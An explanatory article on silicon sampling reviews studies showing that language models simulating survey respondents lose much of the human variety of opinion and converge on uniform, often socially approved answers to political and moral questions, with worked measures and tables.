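# Convergence of simulated survey respondents on a single answer to political and moral questions

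## What simulated respondents are and how agreement among them is measured

A simulated respondent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) prompted to answer a survey question, usually as a person described in the prompt. Researchers, pollsters and market-research companies pool many such answers and use them in place of a human sample. This practice is called silicon sampling, which Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is fast and cheap, but on many political and moral questions the simulated respondents agree with one another far more than people do, often on an answer that looks like the approved one.

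That last sentence contains two claims that need separate evidence, because a simulation can lose the variety of human opinion and settle on an unpopular answer, or keep all the variety and shift everybody a little toward answers that sound good. Much of the work in reading this literature is finding out which of these effects a given number measures.

### Building a silicon sample

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used the usual method. For each of the 2,012 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, in Singapore, they wrote a persona from 14 facts, including age, sex, marital status, home language, education, job, religion and ethnicity. Each prompt began with a passage adapted from the interviewer's script, followed by the persona ("You are a…") and then a question or short block of questions with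 numbered options. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned a code for the chosen option. The researchers cleared the session before sending the next question so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They repeated this process 30 times per person and pooled the 60,360 resulting questionnaires as if real respondents had completed them.

Most studies use this one-question-at-a-time procedure. Of 75 preprints that Lam and colleagues reviewed, 66 used it and 17 put the whole questionnaire into a single prompt, with eight doing both.

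Designs differ most in how they build personas. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, copied 31 attributes, 21 of them personal values, from each of 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey, so every simulated respondent has a human counterpart. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, drew eight attributes independently of one another from the American National Election Studies. Some of their simulated respondents therefore combine traits that rarely go together, and only the aggregate answers can be compared with those of humans. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, compared many ways of building a sample. The setups that most often beat a human benchmark used little or no demographic detail, even though the method is based on personas.

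### Where the variation comes from

Answers in a silicon sample can differ for two reasons: the personas differ, or chance enters the individual call. The chance works as follows. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns every possible next token a score $z$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k/T}}$$

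The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, which the user can often set. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) explain in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* that the probability concentrates on the top token as $T$ approaches 0, and that the probabilities become equal as $T$ grows without limit. Suppose "support" scores 2 points above "oppose" and these are the only options. The model returns "support" 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 73% at 2.

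At a temperature of 0, the software in effect takes the most probable option, so a given prompt always gets the same answer. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) points out that this discards variation that the model's probabilities may well contain. A study run at 0 therefore cannot measure how much one persona's answers would vary. Suchecki and Florès ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0, so they left it out of their repeat test. Their other model, GPT-5-mini, does not let users set the temperature.

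Raising the sampling temperature is a poor way to restore disagreement among simulated respondents. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and got A in all 200 calls. A's logit was more than 14 points higher than B's, which means odds of over a million to one. Bringing a gap of that size back to 70/30 would take a temperature near 17, and the interface allows at most 2. Even without that limit, raising the temperature pushes the answers to every question toward an even split among the options, regardless of public opinion.

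Studies are harder to compare because some researchers count written answers, while others use the probabilities of the first token. According to earlier work cited in *Survey Response Generation* (2025), the most probable first token often differs from the answer that the same model writes out in full.

### The stages of training

Training sets the logits, and it happens in stages.

A base model is trained only to predict text. Its training data include arguments for every side of most public questions, and it continues a document in whatever way those data make likely. It does not reliably follow instructions, so Jang and colleagues gave their base models three worked examples before each question.

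Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. The model is still trained to predict text, but on a much narrower kind of text.

In preference training, people or other models pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then adjust the model so that the preferred kind of response becomes more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes this adjustment straight from those choices.

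In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model that has learned human preferences. Scores can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. "Alignment training" properly means the part that aims to make the model a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, though many papers use the phrase for all of post-training. This broader usage hides differences in how models were trained. Of the model families that Jang and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1 went through RLHF, while the public description of Mistral-7B-v0.3 mentions supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. OLMo-2's developers released a checkpoint after each stage,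 so researchers can identify the stage at which a change occurred.

### Four measures on one example

Suppose 60% of people support a policy and 40% oppose it, and a simulation returns 98% and 2%.

| Measure | People (60/40) | Simulation (98/2) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal share | 0.60 | 0.98 | |
| Variance | 0.24 | 0.0196 | ratio about 8% |
| Entropy, share of maximum | 97% | 14% | |
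| Total variation distance | | | 0.38 |

Modal share is the share of answers that go to the most common option. With support coded 1 and opposition 0, variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share in support, and the variance ratio is the simulated variance divided by the human variance. Entropy is $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share choosing option $i$. It is zero when all answers are the same and highest when they are spread evenly across the options. Dividing entropy by its maximum allows comparison between questions with different numbers of options. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, here ½(0.38 + 0.38) = 0.38, which means that 38% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the human split.

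Variance and entropy measure how varied the simulated answers are, while distance measures how far their shares are from the human ones. If the simulation had returned 40/60, with the majority on the wrong side, its variance and entropy would match the human figures exactly, and only the distance, 0.20, would reveal a problem. A variance ratio near 1 is therefore not evidence of accuracy. A large distance by itself is not evidence of convergence either, since a 22/78 split would again give a distance of 0.38 but keep most of the variety.

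Rating scales complicate measurement further, because variance depends on how far apart the chosen numbers are. On the European Social Survey's question about whether most people can be trusted, scored from 0 to 10, Suchecki and Florès found that 43% of Gemini's answers were the same number, compared with 19% of human answers. Gemini's answers still had the larger variance, because the few numbers it used were far apart.

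Lam and colleagues write that their samples keep about 24% of human variance, but they divided standard deviations, which are the square roots of variances. In the 60/40 example, the ratio of standard deviations is 29% and the ratio of variances is 8%.

### Four findings that pass for one another

Low variation means that repeating a prompt produces the same answer. Jang and colleagues tested this by putting 20 questions from a collection of Pew Research Center surveys to five personas, with 50 calls for each pair of question and persona. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times in 57 of the 100 pairs.

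That result doesn't show what happens when the persona changes. A model is insensitive to the persona if it gives the same answer for a young socialist and an elderly conservative. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu use the term "correct answer" effect for near-identical answers across repeated runs to a question on which people disagree. In one of their follow-up tests, the effect persisted after they changed the demographic details. Other models' answers change with some details but not others. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) found that adding a country to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but the answers barely tracked individuals under any condition.

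An answer can also depend on the order of the options. Park and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 described itself as conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as liberal in 99.3% when they reversed the list. The first result alone would have suggested a firm political identity. Brucks and Toubia, whose work *GYROval* (2026) summarises, found that GPT-4 chose the option in the same position up to 91.67% of the time, and they removed the bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a small model, whose average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the response scale was reversed.

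Researchers can check for bias towards an option's position or letter by shuffling the options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, randomised both, so that a model without such a bias would pick every position equally often. Some agreement remains when the options are reordered. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), where models gave their own verdicts with no persona, 82.7% of question-model pairs produced the same answer in all 33 draws, 12 of which had the options flipped. But many studies never shuffle the options. Chapala and colleagues kept the order fixed, and argue that any position bias is largely the same under every wording they compare. That argument supports the comparison between wordings, but not the comparison with human answers.

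The spread of answers doesn't show whether the answer that simulated respondents converge on is socially approved, so someone has to judge the options. Chapala and colleagues labelled each option desirable, undesirable or safe. For government help with the cost of health insurance, they labelled "increase" desirable, "decrease" undesirable and "no change" safe. They then computed a signed gap, which is positive when simulated respondents lean further toward the desirable end than people do. A simulation in which 98% choose "no change" would have very low variation and no pull toward the desirable option. The researchers also found that the desirable end was the more left-leaning one on every question where they could assign a political direction. A positive gap on these questions could therefore reflect a tendency to give socially approved answers, a political lean, or both.

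### Agreement within a persona and across personas

Pooled figures can look realistic even when disagreement within groups has disappeared. For example, 80% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size might support a policy, while the simulation has everyone in the first group in favour and everyone in the second against. Pooled support would be 60% in reality and 50% in the simulation.

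Pooled support is 60% among people and 50% in the simulation, so total variance is almost the same, at 0.24 and 0.25. Total variance is the sum of the average variance within groups and the variance between group averages. For people, the variance within groups is the mean of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.6, which is 0.20, and the variance between groups is 0.04. In the simulation, the variance within groups is 0 and the variance between groups is 0.25. The ratio of simulated to human total variance is therefore 104%, even though simulated respondents in the same group all give the same answer.

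This is convergence within a persona, in which repeated answers for one described person or group hardly vary. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the same pattern as high diversity across groups and low diversity within them, with each group reduced to a stereotype. Pooled results can just as easily hide convergence across personas, in which different described people give the same answer. If the simulation gave both groups 60% support, the pooled result would match the human one exactly, even though the persona had no effect.

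The European data contain a real counterpart to the two groups. Suchecki and Florès set the variance of human answers to 1 and measured how much of it the 31 attributes could predict, averaged over 15 questions. The attributes predicted 0.19 for people and left 0.81 unexplained, while for Gemini they predicted 0.62 and left 0.26 unexplained. Gemini's total variance of 0.87 would pass most checks on variety, even though the variation among people with the same profile had shrunk by two thirds. Both parts were smaller for GPT-5-mini than for Gemini, with 0.47 predicted and 0.15 unexplained.

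Asking GPT-5-mini the same question repeatedly recovered little of the missing variation. Across three calls per persona, the run-to-run variance was 0.098, equal to 12% of the variance in people's answers that the attributes leave unexplained. Some of that unexplained human variance is noise, since people misread questions and answer differently on different days. But Suchecki and Florès calculated that, for noise to explain the whole difference in predictability between people and GPT-5-mini, more than three quarters of the variation in human answers to the typical question would have to be error.

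A simulation could match each group's answers to every question without matching how individual people combine those answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared complete questionnaires from two American surveys with simulated ones and measured how far each real respondent was from the nearest simulated one. Under the main settings, all six models did worse than a baseline that used no personas and drew each answer independently from the human totals.

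## Repeated psychology experiments: the "correct answer" effect

Park and colleagues found convergence by accident, while testing whether a language model could stand in for the participants in psychology experiments. They took their experiments from Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated 28 published studies, most of them on thousands of people. They left out 14 studies that needed pictures, handwriting, font changes or comparisons between countries, and ran the other 14 on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022 usually known as GPT-3.5.

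Each prompt contained instructions on how to format the answers, the survey and a checklist that repeated the instructions, but no persona. The researchers ran every study about 1,000 times at the default temperature of 1 and kept 14,276 runs. Every run within an experimental condition used identical text, so answers could differ only because tokens were drawn at random. In their preregistered analysis plan, the researchers assumed that this would produce enough variation to analyse.

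In six of the 14 studies, nearly every run gave the same answer to a question on which the analysis depended, so the planned statistics either could not be computed or were meaningless. Park and colleagues called an answer a "correct answer" if at least 99% of runs gave it, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. The name reflects their view that the model answers a question about politics or morals about as predictably as people answer 2 + 2.

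The line between the six failed studies and the other eight is blurry. In a study about child custody, every run denied custody to a parent with extreme traits, compared with 47.6% of people. The unanimous result meets the 99% threshold, but the researchers counted the study as analysable because they could still compute a statistic.

### The eight studies that could be analysed

GPT-3.5 reproduced the original finding in three of the eight studies. It also matched the Many Labs 2 result in three, though not the same three. Many Labs 2, the human replication, confirmed four of the eight original findings, one more than GPT-3.5, but that difference is too small to conclude much from.

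The sizes of the effects are more informative. Psychologists often measure an effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In one of the studies, people rate an expensive scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even though the coat costs more. In Many Labs 2, the average ratings were 5.50 for the scarf and 4.61 for the coat, and d was 0.78. GPT-3.5's averages were 5.97 and 3.99, and its d was 9.25. The gap between its averages was about twice the human gap, but its d was twelve times as large because its standard deviation was around 0.2, compared with around 1.1 for people. With the human standard deviation, the model's averages would have given a d of about 1.7.

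Convergence can help a simulation "replicate" a finding. If nearly all runs in one condition give one number and nearly all runs in the other give a slightly different number, any test of the difference will be significant, even if the result is wrong. For example, people think a student who has not prepared is slightly more likely to be called on in class (d = 0.18), but GPT-3.5 gave the opposite result with a d of 2.49.

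One of the three successful replications also looks doubtful. In the custody study, the model chose the parent with extreme traits in 95.8% of runs when asked whom to award custody to, and in every run when asked whom to deny it. The original study had predicted a pattern of this kind. But a preference for that parent's place in the list would produce the same result, and Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options only in the six studies they could not analyse.

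### The uniform answers next to the human ones

The six failed studies contained nine "correct answers". For each, the researchers ran the question again with the options in reverse order.

| Question | People (Many Labs 2) | GPT-3.5, original order | GPT-3.5, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own political position | 38% liberal, 39% moderate, 23% conservative | 99.6% strongly conservative | 99.3% strongly liberal |
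| Pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five | 83% impermissible | 100% impermissible | 99.3% impermissible |
| Blame for a chairman's harmful side effect, 1 to 7 | mean 6.0 | 100% chose 7 | 93.7% chose 7 |
| Praise for a chairman's helpful side effect, 1 to 7 | mean 2.5 | 99.2% chose 7 | 96.3% chose 1 |
| Film star's kiss or $50, both certain | 51% kiss | 100% kiss | 100% kiss |
| Film star's kiss or $50, each at a 1% chance | 47% kiss | 100% kiss | 54% kiss |
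| Going to a distant shop for a discount on a cheap item | 49% go | 100% go | 100% go |
| Going to a distant shop for a discount on an expensive item | 32% go | 100% go | over 99% go |
| Signing a release for a supermarket advert | 54% sign | 99.7% sign | 92.0% sign |

Park and colleagues counted an answer as robust if at least 90% of runs still gave it after the reversal, and six of the nine passed. This threshold is looser than the 99% they used to define a "correct answer". At 99%, the blame and supermarket answers would also fail, leaving four of the nine.

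The trolley study asks about two cases in which one death saves five people. In the first, which is the one in the table, someone pushes a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Every simulated run judged this impermissible, as did 83% of people, so the simulation kept the majority view and lost the minority one. In the second, someone diverts the trolley so that it kills one person instead. In the simulation, 36% of runs found this permissible, compared with 71% of people. The variance ratio is 112%, but the simulation reversed the majority, and its shares are about twice as far from the human ones as in the pushing case (a total variation distance of 0.35, against 0.17).

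The chairman's story comes from research on how people judge side effects. A company chairman makes a decision that has either a harmful or a beneficial side effect, and people blame him for the harm far more readily than they praise him for the good. When the answer options were in their original order, GPT-3.5 gave maximum blame and maximum praise, so this asymmetry vanished. When the order was reversed, it gave maximum blame and no praise, which is an extreme form of the human asymmetry. A researcher who used only the reversed order would have reported that the human result replicated.

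In the shop study, both versions offer the same $5 saving for a 20-minute drive, once on a $15 item and once on a $125 item. People go more often for the cheap item, although the money is the same. The model always went, so it showed no such bias. (Many Labs 2 had updated the prices for inflation and Park and colleagues had not, which makes the original 1981 sample the closer comparison. There, 68% went for the cheap item and 29% for the expensive one.)

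### Is the uniform answer the approved one?

In some of the nine cases, but not all, the model's answer is what a respectable person would say, as the phrase "correct answer" suggests. Nobody rated the options for social approval, so deciding which cases fit this description is a matter of judgement.

Social approval is a good explanation for refusing to push a man to his death and for blaming someone who causes harm. It could also explain signing the release, which might pass as agreeableness. Driving across town to save $5 is thrifty, but it is hard to see much social pressure to do it. In both answer orders, 100% of simulated respondents preferred a guaranteed kiss from the film star to $50. No obvious norm recommends the kiss, and the cash is, if anything, the safer answer. This firm preference is for the option's content and has little to do with approval.

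Much or all of the uniformity in the other three answers came from the order of the options. The model picked whichever extreme came last on both political identity and praise for the chairman. It picked the 1% chance of a kiss every time when that option came first and 54% of the time when it came second, so both position and content seem to matter. Park and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 favours the first of two options and the last of a long list. Their data show that content can override this, because the model still chose "a lot of blame" in 93.7% of runs after that option moved from the end of a seven-point list to the beginning.

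Shuffling the options would have hidden the problem on the political question. Half the runs would have been strongly liberal and half strongly conservative, with almost none in between. The variance would have exceeded that of the human answers, even though no run reflected a stable view. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a similar pattern in later research, where survey answers depend strongly on the order and labels of the options, and correcting for this pushes them toward an even split.

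Models can also converge on stereotypes, which few people would call approved answers. Park and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that GPT-4 used male pronouns for software engineers 98% of the time, although 22% of software engineers are women.

### Adding personas

Two reviewers objected to comparing 1,000 runs of one prompt with 7,000 different people, because the people differ in age, religion and education, and the prompt gave the model no reason to vary any of these. Park and colleagues responded with a further test on the trolley question.

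The model was told to respond as a person with a random combination of sex, age (20 to 70, in steps of ten), religion, ethnicity and education. It gave 982 answers, covering 384 of the 432 possible combinations, and judged pushing the man impermissible in all of them. If the personas had split as the participants in Many Labs 2 did, about 167 would have judged it permissible.

This is clear evidence of convergence across personas, but only on one question, and an easy one because 83% of people already agree on the answer. The personas had no political views, and all were Christian, Muslim or Jewish, so the test left out non-religious people, who might have been more likely to disagree. The test also doesn't show whether a real person matching a persona's description would have chosen the $50 or refused to drive to the distant shop. Later work on moral questions is much broader.

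### "Liberal" and "conservative" runs with the same morals

The political question opened a longer questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Respondents rate how relevant each concern is to deciding whether something is right or wrong. Human liberals put most weight on harm and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five more evenly. Park and colleagues had obtained about 1,000 "conservative" runs and about 1,000 "liberal" ones by reversing the political options, so they compared both groups with an earlier human survey.

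| Concern (average rating, 0 to 5) | "Liberal" runs | "Conservative" runs | Human liberals | Human conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4.02 | 3.84 | 3.93 | 3.48 |
| Fairness | 4.33 | 4.26 | 4.04 | 3.44 |
| Group loyalty | 2.10 | 2.24 | 2.06 | 3.03 |
| Authority | 3.36 | 3.34 | 1.88 | 2.81 |
| Purity | 2.88 | 3.07 | 1.44 | 2.88 |

The "liberal" and "conservative" runs score nearly the same. On purity, human conservatives score 1.44 points above human liberals, but the "conservative" runs score only 0.19 points above the "liberal" ones. The small differences mostly go in the expected direction. Park and colleagues call this post hoc rationalisation, because the political label is already in the text and the model predicts answers that fit the preceding text.

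Park and colleagues also conclude that both sets of runs lean right, because even the "liberal" runs were closer to human conservatives than to human liberals on all three measures of distance they tried. That is true, but the ratings suggest a different description: GPT-3.5 gave high ratings to nearly everything it was asked about. Human liberals rate some of the concerns low, so high ratings on all of them land closer to conservatives. The gaps between the "liberal" runs and human liberals add up to 3.34 points, and authority and purity account for 2.92 of them. These runs also rated fairness higher than human liberals did and authority higher than human conservatives did. On two of the three measures, they were closest to human moderates. Park and colleagues themselves note that the model valued all five concerns highly, and that the lean may not carry over to other prompts.

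The loss of variety on the same questionnaire was uneven. The variance of the "liberal" runs was about 15% of that of human liberals on fairness, 32% on harm and 132% on purity. These ratios would be lower if the comparison were with people of all political views, who vary more than liberals do. The answers were most uniform on fairness, where hardly anyone would object to a high rating. On the item about whether someone was denied their rights, all but one of 1,030 runs in the original order chose the top of the scale. A pull toward approved answers would produce this pattern, but the evidence here comes from only one questionnaire.

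### Questions that do have a right answer

A similar finding comes from general-knowledge questions, which have objectively correct answers. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) repeated a "wisdom of crowds" experiment, in which individuals guess badly but the median guess is often close to the truth. They put ten questions to 1,500 simulated participants, who differed only in title and surname. They specified in the prompt that the participant could not look anything up and should guess if unsure.

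People's guesses vary widely. When asked for the melting point of aluminium, which is 660°C, the human participants gave a median of 240, and the middle half of their guesses spanned 532 degrees. With text-davinci-003, the same model that Park and colleagues used, the middle half of the guesses were all 660. On all ten questions, including the number of chromosomes in a dog (78), a majority of the simulated participants gave the exact answer. Aher and colleagues named this the hyper-accuracy distortion. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were just as uniform, although GPT-4 rounded the speed of light to 300,000,000 metres per second.

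Hundreds of real people would not all know the melting point of aluminium. The prompt asked what Ms. Huang would write down, but the model gave the correct answer. Something similar may happen with opinion questions, where the model gives its own answer regardless of whom the prompt describes. Unlike the melting point, its answer on whether to push the man can't be checked against a known fact.

Models can also give uniform answers before they give accurate ones. The previous model, text-davinci-002, had a median answer of 38 for the dog's chromosomes, and the middle half of its answers were identical, so most of its simulated participants agreed on a wrong number. Guesses from the original GPT-3, a base model, were spread widely, over 887 degrees for aluminium's melting point. Aher and colleagues suspected that alignment training was the cause, but OpenAI had not published how the models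 in between differed.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups agreed on a final answer to a classic reasoning problem more often than the human groups they were modelled on. When the researchers reworded the problem but kept its logic, agreement was nearly total in the models' reasoning mode, and the agreed answer was usually wrong. But the simulated groups agreed less than people did on a subjective task with no correct answer, so models evidently don't converge on every task.

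Aher and colleagues also simulated the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can accept, or reject and leave both with nothing. With text-davinci-002, acceptance rose with the size of the offer, much as it does among people. It also depended on the players' titles. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Swapping the titles thus changed acceptance by about 40 percentage points, whereas adding five attributes to the trolley question changed nothing.

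### Reruns on newer models

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. In the closest rerun, *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) ran the same 14 studies on four models from 2024: GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Mistral. They collected 1,000 responses per setting and varied the temperature.

At a temperature of 0.1, answers were too uniform to compute an effect in five of GPT-4o's studies and nine of Mistral's. At 1, the setting that Park and colleagues had used, this happened only once across the four models, when Qwen answered the film-star question. That count is not directly comparable with the earlier six out of 14, because Saynova and colleagues counted only cases where no effect could be computed. An answer given in 99.5% of runs would meet the older threshold but would not be included in their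 count. GPT-4o's effect sizes suggest that such nearly uniform answers were common. Its effect for the chairman's side effects was 10.4 at a temperature of 1, whereas no effect in Many Labs 2 exceeds 2.

The added variation also did not make GPT-4o better at predicting how people respond. Saynova and colleagues wanted to predict which findings hold up in human replications. GPT-4o reproduced 57% of the findings that held up when its temperature was 0.5, and 33% when it was 1. It still did not show the human bias in the shop study, as its odds of going to the distant shop barely differed between the cheap and the expensive item. The much smaller Qwen and Mistral models did show the bias. GPT-4o's trolley results are missing at both of the higher temperatures because the researchers dropped any study with too many unusable responses, whether refusals or nonsense.

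Newer models have had much higher replication rates in other experiments. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication efforts in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects from dozens of psychology experiments, but notes a concern that the effects come out too large. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the smallest Qwen 2.5 model failed on six of nine experiments on business decisions, while the largest succeeded on seven. Park and colleagues' 37.5% is therefore a poor guide to what later models can do. But an effect counts as replicated if it is significant and in the right direction, and the scarf and coat examples show that a model can meet that standard with almost no variation within each group, so higher replication rates do not mean that disagreement among simulated respondents has returned.

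In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that different models gave very different responses to newly written items. This suggests that models share no single "correct answer", at least on unfamiliar questions. When the researchers made small wording changes that reversed or greatly altered a question's meaning, the models' answers differed from people's. This was true even of Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments.

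Refusals make the newest reruns harder to interpret. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeats experiments on how party loyalty shapes opinions. In the experiment on a 2007 energy law, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku often gave no answer when the prompt supplied no motive for forming an opinion. The older Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when the prompt pushed it toward a partisan opinion. When a model declines to answer in one condition but answers in another, the difference in results partly reflects which prompts it answered.

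## Moral attitudes and philosophical views in simulated surveys

Lam and colleagues gave their 2,012 simulated Singaporeans two sets of questions from the World Values Survey. Nineteen questions ask how justifiable something is, such as theft or divorce, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The other eight are statements about the effects of immigration on Singapore, to which respondents can answer "disagree", "hard to say" or "agree". GPT-5.4 answered 30 times for each persona at a temperature of 1, so answers could vary both between personas and by chance. The researchers then repeated the survey with the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. They call this fast sampling and the usual method slow sampling.

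### Nineteen moral questions in Singapore

The simulated averages were fairly close to the human ones. On the moral questions, they differed by 0.31 human standard deviations with slow sampling and 0.33 with fast sampling. The errors were larger on immigration, at 0.60 and 0.47 respectively. The simulation was less accurate for individuals, and a simulated respondent gave the same answer as the matching real person only about 40% of the time.

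Simulated answers had little of the variety of human ones. They varied less on all 27 questions, and on eight of them the standard deviation was 0.00 in both versions. Seven of the eight are moral questions about benefits fraud, theft, bribery, wife-beating, violence against other people, terrorism and political violence. GPT-5.4 answered "never justifiable" to these for practically every persona in every run. On the eighth, practically every simulated respondent agreed that immigration offers people from poor countries a better living.

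| Is it justifiable? (1 to 10) | People: mean (SD) | Slow sampling: mean (SD) | Fast sampling: mean (SD) | Variance ratio, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man beating his wife | 1.30 (1.12) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0% |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 (2.20) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0% |
| Fare evasion | 1.80 (1.66) | 1.44 (0.38) | 1.03 (0.12) | 5% |
| Death penalty | 4.70 (2.99) | 5.39 (0.64) | 5.33 (0.69) | 5% |
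| Euthanasia | 4.06 (3.17) | 4.34 (1.18) | 4.10 (1.05) | 14% |
| Divorce | 4.14 (2.86) | 6.02 (1.24) | 6.24 (1.18) | 19% |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 (2.99) | 5.05 (2.08) | 4.20 (1.96) | 48% |

Across all 19 moral questions, the variance ratio with slow sampling averages about 9%.

Nearly all real respondents agree about wife-beating, and the simulation omits the small minority who don't. Real Singaporeans disagree more about benefits fraud, with a standard deviation of 2.20. On both questions, the model gives the rule that nearly anyone would recite if asked, so it is reasonable to say that the simulated respondents share a moral norm. World Values Survey interviewers mostly question people face to face in their own homes, where admitting to tolerance of fraud is awkward. The human answers therefore probably already lean towards what is respectable, and the simulated answers lean further that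 way.

Two weaknesses in the comparison have little effect on this result. The lowest human answer in the data is −2, on scales that start at 0 or 1, so codes for missing answers seem to have stayed in and inflated the human spread, but they can't explain a simulated spread of zero. "Never justifiable" is also always option 1, so a bias toward the first number would look the same as strict moral views. But GPT-5.4's average for divorce was about 6, so it didn't favor 1 on every question.

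### Why homosexuality kept more of its spread

Simulated answers about homosexuality kept more of the variation found in human answers than those to any other question. Lam and colleagues report that their standard deviation was 70% of the human one, which corresponds to 48% of the variance. They suggest that the model identifies homosexuality as Singapore's only active moral dispute and represents both sides of it.

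Simulated answers did not always keep the spread of human answers on contested questions. Singaporeans were as divided over the death penalty as over homosexuality, and slightly more divided over euthanasia, but the simulated answers kept only 5% of the human variance on the death penalty and 14% on euthanasia.

A likelier reason is that the personas contain good clues to views on homosexuality but poor ones to views on the death penalty. Age, religion and education help a model predict whether someone accepts homosexuality, so its answers will differ for a young atheist graduate and an elderly Muslim. The same details are much less helpful for predicting which of the two would support the death penalty.

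The links between questions fit this account. Lam and colleagues measured them with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for answers that predict each other perfectly. Among real Singaporeans, views on fare evasion go with views on tax evasion (0.45) and have little to do with views on homosexuality (0.17). With slow sampling, these figures were 0.13 and 0.46. Homosexuality and euthanasia were also far more closely linked in the simulation (0.62) than among people (0.28). This is roughly what would happen if the model sorted personas into traditional and permissive types and then answered everything accordingly, down to whether it is acceptable to dodge a bus fare. (Simulated answers on tax evasion hardly varied, which in part forces the 0.13.)

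The 30 copies of each person would agree about homosexuality if the remaining variety consists of group stereotypes, and differ if the model has kept some real disagreement. Lam and colleagues pooled the copies instead of comparing them with one another, so their figures can't show which is the case.

The study can't directly show whether a stereotype of Singapore shaped the answers, because every prompt named the country and no comparison run named a different country or none. Simulated Singaporeans were more accepting than real ones of homosexuality, divorce, abortion and sex outside marriage, whereas a stereotype of a conservative Asian society would have made them less accepting. The answers on the death penalty fit a national stereotype better, since Singapore retains it and the simulated answers cluster tightly a little above the human average.

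On immigration, the model seems to have given a generic favourable answer that does not reflect local facts. Real Singaporeans tended to disagree that immigration gives asylum to persecuted people, with a mean of 0.52 out of 2, perhaps because their country does not take in refugees. The simulated mean was 1.76 with slow sampling. The model also seems to have tended to agree with statements regardless of their content. Four of the eight statements praise immigration and four criticise it, and Lam and colleagues reversed the scores of the critical ones so that a high score is always favourable. A bias in favour of immigration would raise all eight scores, while a tendency to agree with any statement would raise scores on the favourable statements and lower them on the critical ones. With slow sampling, scores on the favourable statements were too high by 0.82 on average, and scores on the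 critical ones by only 0.19, which looks like a mixture of the two effects.

### Simulated philosophers

Professional philosophers are a harder test because they disagree widely and few of their disputes have a socially expected answer. Their average answers are not especially hard to simulate. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), simulated physicists and philosophers of science rated 30 statements, and their mean agreement differed from that of their human counterparts by an average of 8.4 and 8.9 percentage points, respectively.

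Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, studied the disagreement behind such averages. They collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers who had posted their own answers to questions from the PhilPapers Survey, a large survey of the profession. From each profile they built a persona that listed the philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests. Six models and one retrained version then answered 100 questions as each philosopher. Shi and Haupt scored every answer from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), with "agnostic" at 0.5, and compared the variance on each question.

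The variance averaged 0.062 for people and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models, a variance ratio of 42% to 70%. Shi and Haupt report a larger loss on their project page, where the human variance is 1.8 to 3.6 times the models' variance instead of 1.4 to 2.4 times. The page describes a different rule for choosing which answer option to score, so the size of the loss partly depends on such choices. The models ran at a temperature of 0, so all of the remaining variety came from differences between personas.

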